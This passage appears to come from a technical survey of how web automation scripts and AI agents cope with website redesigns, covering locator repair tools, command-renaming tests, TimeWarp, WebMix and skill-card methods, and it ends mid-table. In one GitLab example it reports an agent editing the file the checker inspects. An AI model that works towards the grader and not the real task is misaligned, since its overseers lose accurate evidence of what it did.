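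This also happens on large commercial sites. Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, give an example from Zoom's home page. In September 2022, a locator for the second item in the top menu led to a phone number. Four months later, the same locator led to "Support".

A script may run past the step that a page change broke and stop at a later step that has nothing wrong with it. Hammoudi describes a registration form from which a developer removes the name box. A script that finds elements by counting them then selects "Female" instead of "Male". It stops a few steps later, when it checks for a warning about the empty name box and finds none. This resembles compounding error, but the original cause is the change to the page.

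In that example, the script stops only because the tester had added a check for the warning. A recording of ordinary office work contains no such checks unless somebody adds them, so the same mistake could go unnoticed.

Stocco and colleagues found few wrong matches. Their results table lists 30 among the 733 breakages, although their text says 38. They observed no silent breakages, their term for silent failures, but they recorded breakages as they came up during test runs, and silent ones are easy to miss that way. Their tests also checked the results. For office scripts without such checks, 4% or 5% of breakages is probably too low an estimate for wrong matches, and zero is almost certainly too low for silent breakages.

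### Scripts from 2023 on later websites

Researchers can choose when to update an open-source application they have installed, but they can't control when a commercial website changes. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, therefore tested scripts on live sites. They converted the human recordings in Mind2Web, which date from mid-2023, into 2,052 scripts for Selenium, a widely used browser-control tool. In late 2024 they ran the longest script for each of 120 websites, and all 120 scripts failed.

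Most scripts had more than one problem. These were the most common causes, along with pop-ups, which were surprisingly rare:

| Cause | Scripts affected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or fragile locator | 99 |
| Small interface change, often a side effect of other work | 69 |
| Input tied to a past date or other outdated condition | 42 |
| Steps added, removed or changed | 30 |
| Selenium couldn't locate certain kinds of element | 29 |
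| Selenium treated an element as ready when it wasn't | 26 |
| The site's own pop-ups | 8 |

Outdated inputs can break a script even when the site hasn't changed. For example, a travel booking recorded in 2023 uses 2023 dates, and sites don't sell tickets for dates that have passed.

Timing can also break a script on an unchanged site. On the travel site Agoda, a script chooses the ages of two children from two menus. After it picks the first child's age, the first menu takes a moment to disappear. If the script looks for the second child's age, "7 years old", too soon, it can find that option in the first menu, which disappears before the script clicks. This happened even though Zhang, Yao and colleagues had set their scripts to wait until elements were ready.

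The failure of all 120 scripts is an imperfect measure of drift. The researchers generated the scripts from saved copies of the pages and first ran them in late 2024, so some might have failed in 2023 too. For example, Selenium might fail to scroll a button into view even if the site hasn't been redesigned. On the other hand, the researchers left out 17 of Mind2Web's 137 sites because the sites had closed or blocked the scripts with CAPTCHAs or two-step verification. Office scripts can run into these problems too.

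The second round of the study is a better test because the researchers first repaired every script by hand. Each time a script stopped, they looked at the error message and a screenshot, fixed the cause and reran it. They counted a script as repaired only after it had passed at least twice. When they ran all 120 scripts again about six months later, in early 2025, 98 failed, which is the 81.7% failure rate in the paper's abstract.

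Of the 98 new failures, small interface changes caused 50, locators 24, changed steps 12 and outdated inputs 5. The other 7 came from timing, pop-ups and unusual page structures.

This figure is higher than it would be for a typical recording because the sample used the longest scripts available for each site, and a long script has more places to break. If a script has 20 steps and each breaks independently, an 18% chance of surviving six months means that about 8% of steps break in that time. A five-step script on the same sites would then have about a 65% chance of surviving six months. Each script also began with one locator per element, chosen from up to ten possible kinds. A script that could fall back on the others might have lasted longer.

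Zhang, Yao and colleagues recommend that developers give every control a stable attribute reserved for testing. This is good advice for a company that automates its own software, but a customer of an expenses vendor can't insist on it. It also isn't foolproof, since some of the changes that broke the repaired scripts were to identifiers and test attributes like these.

### Finding the element again

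A repair tool tries to find the element on the new page that corresponds to the one the script used before. It can compare the elements' properties or images, or query a language model.

Similo, which Kluge and Stocco studied in detail, compares properties. While the script still works, it saves 14 properties of the target element $T$, such as its tag, identifier, visible text, size, location and the text around it. When the locator breaks, it gives every element $C$ on the new page a score,

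$$\text{score}(C)=\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{sim}_i(T,C),$$

and returns the element with the highest one. Each similarity is between 0 and 1. Five properties that tend to be stable or distinctive, including the tag, the identifier and the visible text, have a weight of 1.5, and the other nine have a weight of 0.5, so the maximum score is 12. Renaming the identifier of the amount box would cost it no more than 2 points (1.5 for the identifier and up to 0.5 for a path that includes it). It would probably still beat every other box on the form.

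Kluge and Stocco tested Similo on pairs of old and new versions of well-known websites. It found the right element for 79.6% of broken locators when the versions were 12 to 60 months apart, and for 95.8% when they were four months apart. New weights raised the four-month figure to 98.8%, but the researchers had tuned them on the same set of pages. Weights tuned on the older benchmark gave 97.3%. The four-month set contains only home pages, which have many links and images but few of the tables and selection menus that fill an expenses system.

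Comparing elements one at a time ignores how they fit together. Erratum, a tool by Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues (2021), matches the whole tree of the old page to the whole tree of the new one. If it confidently recognises a menu, it uses the menu to identify the less distinctive links inside. Its developers report that it was 67% more accurate on average than WATER, an older tool that compares element properties. Their benchmark covered more than 650 web applications, though it mixed artificial changes with real ones.

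Stocco and colleagues' tool, VISTA, uses images instead. It saves an image of each element while the script still works. On the new version, it looks for a matching image before every step, even if the locator has found something. When it finds a match, it looks up which element is at that position in the browser. If the image isn't on the page, VISTA searches the pages one click away, so it can discover a new "Next" button. If it still finds nothing, it suggests deleting the step. A tester then confirms or rejects each suggestion.

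VISTA's first suggestion was correct for 81% of the 733 breakages, compared with 57% for the VISTA team's implementation of WATER's rules. The difference was greatest for wrong matches, where VISTA repaired 25 of 30 and the WATER rules repaired none. Those rules accepted the wrong element as plausible, while VISTA checked its appearance. VISTA also repaired 11 of the 33 cases in which the element had moved to another page, and the WATER rules repaired none.

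Visual repair can fail when an element looks very different but has kept its attributes. This happened with a button in three cases, where VISTA failed and the WATER rules succeeded. Brisset and colleagues add that visual repair tends to fail when a site changes its language or visual design. It also can't find an element that appears only after some interaction, such as an option in a closed menu.

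In one extension of Similo, the tool selects the ten best candidate elements and GPT-4 picks one, with a reported success rate of 95.0%. Kluge and Stocco reached 95.5% on almost the same data without a language model, by combining two scoring methods and tuning the weights on that data. GPT-4 may therefore have added little that better weights couldn't. Both figures count a choice as correct if it overlaps the right element, which is enough for a click but not always for typing.

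The other role is closer to what a human tester does. Zhang, Yao and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the code of each of their 98 newly broken scripts, the error message, the failing line and a screenshot with numbered page elements. The model didn't need a saved copy of the old page, and it could change any part of the script rather than just a locator. It proposed up to five fixes per script, and at least one worked for 81 of the 98. It did well on small interface changes (46 of 50) and changed steps (10 of 12), but it fixed none of the 7 failures in the mixed group, which included the timing problems and the pop-up. Newer models may well do better, as o3 dates from early 2025.

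| Method | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| WATER's rules | First suggestion was correct | 57% of 733 |
| VISTA | First suggestion was correct | 81% of 733 |
| Similo, 12 to 60 months | Found the exact element | 80% of 510 |
| Similo, 4 months | Found the exact element | 96% of 2,012 |
| o3 | One of up to five fixes got past the failed step | 83% of 98 |

The rates aren't comparable across studies. The test for o3 was the most lenient, because a fix only had to get the script past the step where it had stopped. A fix that clicked the wrong button could in principle pass, and the script could still fail at the next step.

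### Confident wrong repairs

Similo always returns an element, even if the right one isn't on the page. On Zoom's redesigned home page, it mistook "Sign Up Free" for the old "Join" button. The tag on "Join" had changed, while "Sign Up Free" had the tag "Join" used to have and was in a similar place with similar text around it.

Such a mistake wastes a tester's afternoon, but in a script that does real work it can be worse than having no repair at all. Suppose a script encounters 100 broken locators in a year. Without repair, it stops 100 times, and someone has to look at it each time. With Similo's four-month success rate, it finds the right element about 96 times and acts on a wrong one about 4 times. Repair leaves far less work for the person in charge, but the script now takes about four wrong actions that it would not have taken before, and some may go unnoticed.

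The risk of error grows with each repair in a run. If a redesign breaks five locators in the expense script and each repair is right 95.8% of the time, all five will be right in about 81% of runs. At the 79.6% rate for older recordings, this falls to 32%. These figures assume the errors are independent, which they may not be on a page where everything has moved.

One precaution is to stop when the best score is low. Kluge and Stocco built this into a library for Selenium that warns the developer about weak matches. The precaution should help when the target has disappeared and nothing on the page resembles it. It is less likely to help with "Sign Up Free", which scored well because it resembled the old button.

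The library also calls Similo only when the original locator finds nothing. On the new AddressBook, the locator for "Company" finds the "Nickname" box, so the library would use that box without comparing any scores. Catching this error requires a check before every step, as in VISTA, or a check of the completed form before the script submits it.

Automatic updates can also cause a wrong match to be repeated. After the library finds a match, it saves the element's new properties, so that the next comparison covers a few weeks of changes instead of several years. This is sensible because Similo does much better over short intervals. But if the library matched the wrong element, such as "Sign Up Free", it saves that element's properties, and the same element would be a perfect match on the next run.

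VISTA's suggestion to delete a step carries a similar risk. If the vendor moves the receipt upload into a menu, VISTA may not find it and may suggest deleting that step. A tester would probably notice, but an unattended script that accepted the suggestion would file every later claim without a receipt.

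## Trained agents on a changed interface

A trained policy should handle a redesign better than a replay script because it has no stored locators to break, but whether it does depends on what it learned. If the vendor replaces the category menu with a search box, a policy that learned to find the field for the expense type will probably still work, while one that learned to click the second control after "Add item" probably won't. Both policies file the claim correctly on the original form, and both can have the same loss on the recordings.

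*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *interface shortcut* for success that depends on patterns specific to the training interface, such as the exact name of a command. As in causal confusion, the agent relies on the wrong cue, but this cue keeps working until someone changes the interface.

### Renaming the agent's commands

The PIPE test changes only the names of the commands that an agent can use. In WebShop, an agent normally writes `search` or `click`, followed by the search terms or the item to click. One altered version renames these commands `query` and `select`, and another renames them `z1` and `z2`. The products, pages and tasks stay the same, and the prompt still describes what each command does. The environment rejects any call that uses an old name.

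AgentLM is a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on recorded runs in AgentBench, a collection of test environments that includes WebShop. The table compares it with three OpenAI models that, as far as is publicly known, had no such fine-tuning. Scores measure how well the chosen product matched the request.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
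| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentLM-14B appears to be the best model in the table at the shopping task when the commands have their original names. After the renaming, it can hardly do the task, even though its prompt explains the new commands.

The logs suggest that part of the reason is that fine-tuned agents keep using the old command names. In a version of WebShop from a different collection, AgentGym, where `press` replaced `click`, a fine-tuned agent tried to click a product option. The environment returned an error saying that `click` was invalid and to use `press`, but the agent's next action was another `click`. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory with 26 commands, a fine-tuned Gemma3-4B model used old names 13 to 14 times per task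 on average, compared with at most 0.15 times before fine-tuning.

The renaming caused the first failure in this log, though the series of failed actions on the same screen could easily be mistaken for compounding error. The later failures may have a second cause, because each rejected `click` stays in the agent's context and may make another `click` more likely, as wrong sums did in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment. PIPE doesn't separate the effect of the renaming from the effect of earlier failures.

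The drop in scores is also hard to predict across environments. On AgentBench's database tasks, AgentLM-70B fell from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms and 13.3 with meaningless names, while the two smaller AgentLM models did not drop at all. Agent-FLAN, another model fine-tuned on AgentBench runs, was trained with the aim of avoiding overfitting to a particular format. It was often less affected than AgentLM, but its scores also had less room to fall, since they were 0 and 2.5 in two of the six environments before any renaming. On WebShop, it still fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and 0 with meaningless names.

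### The same models before and after training

The AgentLM results compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 and Gemma3 models themselves and tested each one before and after. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B in three environments, including the simulated household ALFWorld:

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
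|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |

Training helped on WebShop whatever the commands were called. On SciWorld, it added 26 points with the original names but only 12 and 9 with the two new sets, so more than half of the improvement depended on the original names. On ALFWorld, training helped slightly with the original names but made the model worse with both new sets. Tests using only the original names would have shown improvement on all three benchmarks.

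After the renaming, all four fine-tuned models still scored higher than their untrained versions on SciWorld and WebShop. Fine-tuning therefore taught them something about the tasks as well as the names, in proportions that varied a lot.

Changing WebShop's interface severely hurts AgentLM but barely affects Qwen3-8B. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since AgentGym's data includes 3,930 WebShop runs and AgentLM's only 351. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what commands mean when there are few commands and many examples, but memorise names when there are many commands and few examples. WebShop has 2 commands, ALFWorld 13 and SciWorld 26, which fits the results in the table. But AgentLM also uses much older base models, and nobody varied the number of runs while holding the model fixed, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

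GPT-5 mini's results are harder to explain. On AgentBench's WebShop, it handled synonyms, but its score collapsed with `z1` and `z2`. On AgentGym's version, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 under both renamings, yet it never used an old name, so the drop didn't come from the fine-tuned agents' habit of using old names. A large drop after renaming is therefore not enough to diagnose an interface shortcut, and checking the log for old names is a useful second test.

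How much a changed interface hurts an agent can also depend on how long it was trained. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over AgentLM's training data and tested it after each pass. On the database tasks, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with the new ones, and further training then closed much of the gap between the two scores. On SciWorld, the gap never closed. Developers usually keep the version of a model that scores best in validation. If they validate only on the original interface, that version may be one of the most sensitive to interface changes.

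### When both names work

Another version of the test accepts both the old name and a synonym for every command, and counts which one the agent uses. For each task, Gu and colleagues divide the number of old-name calls by the number of new-name calls, adding 1 to each to avoid dividing by zero. They then take the geometric mean over all $K$ tasks:

$$\text{interface reliance}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right).$$

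A value of 1 means no preference. The geometric mean keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result. If an agent makes 20 old-name calls in one task and a single new-name call in another, the two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the geometric mean is about 3.2. The researchers also ran every test twice with the names listed in a different order, because an agent might prefer whichever name comes first.

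On SciWorld, the fine-tuned models scored between 2.7 and 7.7, and the untrained ones scored between 0.2 and 1.1. These scores support the shortcut explanation, since the fine-tuned agents preferred the old names even when they could choose freely.

On AgentBench's WebShop, however, the two larger AgentLM models scored 1.00 and 0.93, which indicates little or no preference for the old names in the environment with the largest collapse. Seeing the old names in the prompt may have made the task familiar enough for the agent to use either set. The score could also be misleading, because a task in which the agent makes no recognisable call of either kind contributes a ratio of exactly 1. Without the raw counts, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

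PIPE also differs from interface drift. An agent's developer decides whether its command is called `click` or `press`, whereas a vendor redesigning an expenses site can change only what there is to click on. PIPE shows that fine-tuning can tie an agent to arbitrary details, but measuring the effect of a redesign requires changing the website itself.

### Six versions of three websites

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on changed interfaces using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate web design from around 2000 to the mid-2020s, and version 6 is plain and minimal. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks in all. One goal, for example, is to find out how many sound bars the shop sells for under $150.

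The versions differ in function as well as appearance. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. On the version 5 news site, the agent has to click an icon to reveal the search box, and the version 5 shop has pop-up advertisements. Older versions of the shop put product details on separate pages, while newer ones put them in tabs, so the same goal can require a different sequence of actions. The average number of controls on a shop page ranges from 4 to 35 across versions.

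People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version. The differences below therefore don't arise because some versions are harder for everyone.

The agent in the table is Qwen-3 4B, a small open model that reads the accessibility tree. The lower three rows use the improved training method described later.

| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
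| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the agent's score by one percentage point on version 1 and lowered it by nine on version 5. The agent does worse the further a design is from the one in its training data, at least across the five historical versions. Training on version 5 produced roughly the same pattern in reverse, with the largest loss on version 1.

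Each percentage comes from 309 attempts (103 test goals, three runs each), so the one-point gain is only three extra successes. The fall from 71 successes on version 1 to 30 on version 5 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

The other models' results complicate this finding. Llama-3.1 8B completed at most 1% of tasks on any version before training. After training on version 1, it improved on every version, but unevenly, completing 18.1% of tasks on version 1 and 7.1% on version 5. After the same training, a Qwen-3 4B variant that reasons before answering fell from 29.1% to 14.6% on version 1. An interface shortcut would have improved its performance on that familiar design, so it doesn't explain the drop.

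Agents that were not trained on demonstrations can also be sensitive to the interface. When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a model that can read images, received screenshots with numbered labels on the controls, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the worst version of the interface to 21.4% on the best. When it received the accessibility tree instead, it scored between 19.4% and 27.5%. The visual design changed more than the underlying text, so an agent relying on screenshots had more to adapt to.

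### Plain cloning on every version

Collecting demonstrations on every available version and training an agent to imitate them all did not work on its own. The table shows overall success across the six versions, broken down by what the model learned to write at each step.

| What the model learned to write | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.4 | 28.8 | 0.7 |
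| Actions, version 6 only | 19.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Actions, all versions | 18.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Actions and reasoning, all versions | 27.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Actions, reasoning, plan and memory, all versions | 37.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

Qwen-3 4B scored 18.5% after training with actions only on all six versions, slightly below its untrained score. Changed interfaces don't fully explain the failure, because the model cloned on version 6 scored 18.1% on that same version, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model.

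Part of the explanation is probably that, at each step, these agents receive the current page and their own earlier responses, but not the earlier pages. If those responses contain only clicks, the agent loses whatever it read on the earlier pages. Suppose an expense agent reads £23.40 on a receipt in one browser tab and then switches to the form. It will still have the amount only if its response included a note such as "fare: £23.40" along with "switch tab". A policy cloned from demonstrations that contain only actions never learns to write such notes.

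Ishmam and Marino tested every agent with reasoning, planning and memory switched on, so a model trained to write only actions had to produce kinds of text missing from its training.

### A plan that works on every version

A list of clicks recorded on one version is no use on another, but a description of what to achieve often is. "Add an item for the taxi fare, attach the receipt and check the total before submitting" still makes sense after the vendor moves the menu. The method that Ishmam and Marino propose starts from such a description:

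1. A model drafts a plan from the goal and the correct answer.
2. A person tries the task on one version of the site and refines the plan, adding checkpoints and avoiding anything specific to that version.
3. A teacher agent, GPT-5, receives the goal, the answer and the plan, and carries out the task on every version. At each step, it writes an action, its reasoning, its current plan and notes for its memory.
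4. A program checks each result and discards the failures.
5. The student model learns to reproduce the teacher's whole response.

The training loss is still that of behavioural cloning, with a longer answer to predict. If $c_t$, $p_t$ and $m_t$ are the reasoning, plan and memory at step $t$, each step adds

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t, c_t, p_t, m_t \mid h_t).$$

The teacher succeeded on 757 of the 768 training tasks. This is less impressive than it looks, because the teacher already knew the answer and only had to find a way to reach it.

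To find out which parts of the response matter, the researchers trained Qwen-3 4B on different combinations and tested it on version 6. Training on actions alone gave a success rate of 23.3%. Adding only reasoning raised it to 25.9%, only memory to 25.2%, and only the plan to 29.5%. Adding the plan and memory together raised it to 35.9%, and adding all three raised it to 38.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the plan and memory, with reasoning adding 2.6 points on top of them. The gain was largest on tasks that span several sites, where success rose from 21.7% to 49.3%, as one would expect if the agent needs to carry information from one page to another.

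The reasoning version of Qwen-3 4B is an exception, since even the full method left it slightly worse than no training. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the teacher's way of reasoning may not suit a student that already has its own. A company choosing a model to fine-tune may therefore find that a better starting model gains less from demonstrations, or even gets worse.

If GPT-5 can follow the plan on the new version of a site, the company could have GPT-5 do the work instead of training a small student, with the plan stored as text outside the model's weights. Training the student makes sense mainly where cost or privacy rules out sending every claim to a large commercial model.

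### A version left out of training

A company can train an agent only on versions of its expenses site that already exist, so the relevant test is how the agent does on a version it has never seen. After training on versions 1 to 5, Qwen-3 4B completed 29.7% of tasks on version 6, compared with 23.0% without that training. It did almost as well on version 6 as on the five versions in its training data.

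However, version 6 doesn't represent a cluttered future redesign, because its design is clean and minimal and the untrained model performed better on it than on the other five. Training on five versions also used about five times as many runs as training on one. In a separate comparison, performance under the improved method kept rising roughly in proportion to the amount of training data, so some of the advantage over single-version training may have come from the quantity of data rather than its variety. Comparing training on five versions with training on the same total number of runs from one version would settle this.

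The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 26.2% on the unseen version, while the reasoning version of Qwen-3 4B fell from 29.5% to 27.9%.

A vendor's customer usually has access to only one version of the site at a time. Ishmam and Marino suggest either building several versions or waiting for the site to change, then running the teacher again with the old plans. Reusing the plans saves people from recording everything again, but it doesn't work for every change. If the new form requires a project code, a plan written for the old form won't include one, and the teacher can't deduce it from the page.

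Training on each new version as it arrives can make a model worse at the version it learned before. When the researchers trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, the models' performance on version 6 fell. A company that has moved everyone to the new form may not care, but the loss would matter during a gradual rollout, when some employees still see the old form, or if the vendor cancels the redesign.

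### Recordings made by people

None of these experiments trained agents on recordings of people at work. AgentLM learned from runs by other models, and the TimeWarp students learned from GPT-5. It is unclear whether recordings of people would produce more shortcuts or fewer. People take more varied routes through a site, which might make a model less likely to memorise one of them. But one employee who has filed the same form for years may be more repetitive than any model.

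A screen recording also lacks the plan and notes, the parts of the response that helped most. It shows that the employee switched tabs and typed 23.40, but not that she was keeping the fare in mind or had two more items to add. A model could write the plan and notes afterwards, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for OpenCUA. The narration that Anthropic recommends might also supply some of this, but nobody has tested whether plans from either source protect an agent against a redesign.

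The fine-tuned models were also small or old. Most had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the one large model, AgentLM-70B, was based on Llama 2. On TimeWarp, the best trained agent completed only 37.7% of tasks that people almost always finish. These results don't show whether a stronger model would generalise better from the same data or memorise it more thoroughly.

### Mixing old adapters for a new design

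Retraining an agent after every redesign is slow, even when demonstrations are easy to collect. *Don't Retrain, Remix* (Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino, 2026) describes WebMix, which adjusts an agent to a new interface without any training on that interface. WebMix uses low-rank adapters, small sets of weight changes that a developer can add to a model without altering its original weights.

The developer first trains one adapter on demonstrations from each known interface. An extra term in the training loss discourages each adapter from changing the model's behaviour on the other interfaces. When a new interface appears, a scout agent explores it and writes a short manual. A small network called a router takes a numerical summary of the manual and decides how much of each adapter to use. If $\Delta W_k$ is the change that adapter $k$ makes to a weight matrix $W$, the new agent uses

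$$W+\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,\Delta W_k,$$

where the coefficients $c_k$ are positive and add up to 1. The router only has to choose $K$ numbers, which it can learn from a handful of interfaces. Generating a complete new adapter would require predicting millions.

The researchers tested WebMix on TimeWarp by leaving out version 1 and version 5 in turn. These are the success rates for Qwen-3.5 4B, a newer model than the one in the earlier tables:

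| Method | Version 1 | Version 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.5 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Examples from other versions in the prompt | 19.7 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| One adapter trained on other versions | 26.5 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| WebMix | 30.4 | 24.6 | 27.5 |
| One adapter trained on the tested version | 27.5 | 23.3 | 25.4 |

WebMix did slightly better than an adapter trained on the test version itself, which suggests that training on several other designs can work as well as training on the new one. But an ordinary adapter trained on the other versions already achieved most of the improvement. WebMix succeeded 20 more times than that adapter in 618 attempts, and its lead was even smaller with Llama-3.1 8B (18.8% against 17.0%). Version 5 is the more realistic of the two tests, because the other uses a design in the style of 2000, which companies rarely adopt in a redesign. The gain on version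 5 was 2.6 points.

The gains were larger on a different kind of site. When Ishmam and colleagues left the encyclopedia, the news site or the shop out of training, WebMix completed 33.8% of tasks on the missing site, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary adapter and 22.9% without training. However, the scout had more help in this test, because it attempted a task from the new site's training set and the model writing the manual could read a reference procedure with the answer removed. Without the scout's manual, the same mixing method completed 29.2%. The score was lower after three or five practice tasks than after one.

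When a known site is redesigned, the scout explores it without performing any tasks, which makes WebMix easier to use on a live expenses system than methods that need practice claims. However, Ishmam and colleagues use the manual only to choose the mix of adapters, not as instructions for the agent. If the scout notes that a project code is now compulsory, the note can shift the coefficients slightly, but the agent still has to discover the requirement when it reaches the form.

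## Skills written from experience and reused on a changed site

WebMix's scout writes a manual for the new interface, but the agent doing the task never reads it. A skill gives that agent this kind of notes. Like the plans in TimeWarp, a skill stores what the employee was trying to do rather than her clicks, so it should still work after a redesign that doesn't change the procedure.

### From a browsing trace to a skill card

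BrowserBC, which Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, turns recordings of people into skills of this kind. Despite the title, it doesn't train a policy. It has four stages:

1. **Cleaning.** The system drops misclicks, idle waits and repeated attempts, then cuts the rest of the recording into meaningful pieces, such as "add an item". For each piece, it keeps the instruction, summaries of the page before and after, a summary of what the person did, the site's feedback and the outcome.
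2. **Writing.** A language model turns these pieces into a skill card, a text with fixed fields. Its instructions are to leave out coordinates, element identifiers and details of the session.
3. **Filing.** The system adds the card to a library, merges it with a card that has the same purpose and conditions, or links it to a more general card as a special case.
4. **Use.** The system retrieves the cards closest to a new task and adds them to the agent's prompt. The agent chooses each action from the live page and should trust the page if it conflicts with the card.

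A card for the taxi claim might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent and scope | File a claim for one taxi fare |
| Preconditions | Logged in, with the date, amount and receipt file available |
| Steps | Start a report, add an item, choose the taxi expense type, enter the date and amount, attach the receipt, submit |
| Signs of progress | The item appears in the report with the right total |
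| Completion evidence | A confirmation page with a report number |
| Failures and recovery | If the form asks for a distance, the expense type is wrong, so change it |
| Things to avoid | Submitting without a receipt |
| Provenance | The recording behind the card |

The recovery field covers failures, which a clean recording doesn't contain. Jiang and colleagues use failed attempts to find missing preconditions and recovery steps, but they also allow a card based on a single successful recording. The model then has to predict what might go wrong from its general knowledge. It may correctly predict problems with a menu, but it's less likely to predict that this company's finance department rejects claims without a cost centre.

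### What BrowserBC's results measure

Jiang and colleagues compared the same agent with and without skill cards, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to write the cards and to do the tasks. On WebArena-Hard, which has 258 tasks on six self-hosted websites, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% with the cards. On ClawBench, which has 152 tasks on live commercial websites, it rose from 32.9% to 68.4%. The agent also needed fewer actions. On WebArena-Hard, its average fell from 31.2 tool calls per task to 22.7.

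These are large gains, but the cards were closely matched to the test. On WebArena-Hard, each card came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks. On ClawBench, each task had a card for that case or its domain, and the model writing the card could use the benchmark's marking criteria as well as human demonstrations. An audit removed answers and private values, but a card could still include what to check before submitting. In one GitLab example, the agent without a card changed a plausible project setting, while the agent with a card edited the HTML file that the checker inspects. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing what the task's author meant.

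This is less of a problem for someone who records an expense claim so she can repeat it, since she wants the skill to capture what *she* meant. But it makes the results a poor guide to how a card would help with a different task.

These results are also weak evidence that the cards still work after a site is redesigned. The WebArena-Hard sites don't change. ClawBench's sites can change between runs, and Jiang and colleagues take the large gain there as a sign that the cards don't depend on page details. But they don't report how much the sites changed between the demonstration and the test, so most of the tasks may have run on nearly the same pages. They list robustness to page perturbations as something they measure, but they report no test of it.

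One result supports having the agent follow the live page when it conflicts with the card. Requiring the agent to follow the card regardless lowered success on WebArena-Hard from 81.4% to 77.5%, a loss of ten tasks. Some of the instructions were wrong for the situation even on sites that hadn't changed.

How well the cards are written also matters. On 30 read-only tasks, a smaller agent with cards from Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77%, one task fewer than the larger agent's 80%. Cards from Qwen-3.7-plus improved either agent's results only slightly. Even good cards don't prevent every failure. On a separate set of 30 desktop tasks, the agent solved 11 without a skill and 6 more with one. It failed the other 13 either way because of problems such as dialogs, file pickers and the wrong window being active.

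### Text workflows and executable skills

BrowserBC's cards contain only text, but many systems store skills as code. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, compare four systems that learn skills from an agent's own experience on a website:

| System | What it stores | Where the skills come from |
|---|---|---|
| AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) | Text workflows that the agent reads in its prompt | A model summarises successful runs |
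| ASI | Python functions, such as `search_product(name)` | A model writes them from successful runs |
| SkillWeaver | Functions for Playwright, a browser-control library | The agent explores the site, practises and debugs |
| WALT | Tools with defined inputs | The agent finds functions that the site offers, then demonstrates and tests each one |

An executable skill saves the agent from planning every click, but any locators it contains can break just as they do in a replay script. Unlike the script, the agent can see the error and continue with ordinary clicks. WALT avoids some of these failures by replacing clicks, where possible, with direct requests to a URL or API. These requests may still work after a layout change, but a new version of the software may break them.

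An out-of-date text workflow can mislead an agent without raising an error. It may store details of the site as well as intent. Each step of an AWM workflow records the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action it took. AWM replaces specific values such as product names with variables, but the workflow can still describe a route that exists only in the old version of the site.

ASI keeps a function only if it passes three checks: the task still succeeds when the run uses the function, the run actually calls it, and every call changes something on the site. These checks all happen on the version of the site where the agent learned the skill, so passing them doesn't show that the function will work after an update.

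### The same tasks on a newer version

Chen and colleagues built SkillShift-Bench to test what happens after such an update. It has 355 tasks on three kinds of self-hosted site. Agents learn skills on an older version of each site and then attempt the tasks on both the older and newer versions. GitLab, a site for software development, goes from version 12.0.0 to 16.0.6, and Magento, which runs online shops, goes from 1.9.3 to 2.4.6. WordPress, which manages website content, keeps the same data but changes its visual theme.

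The goal, the relevant records, the functions needed and the marking criteria stay the same. The researchers also checked by hand that every task had a solution in all six conditions. Each of the two versions of the site is tested as it is, with altered page details, and with a pop-up. The altered pages have different fonts, spacing and button styles, and some have different identifiers and HTML tags. The pop-up covers the whole screen and blocks every click until the agent closes it, and it then doesn't return during that task.

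These are the success rates, averaged over DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The last row is the average of the four systems.

| System | Old site | Old, altered page | Old, pop-up | New site | New, altered page | New, pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
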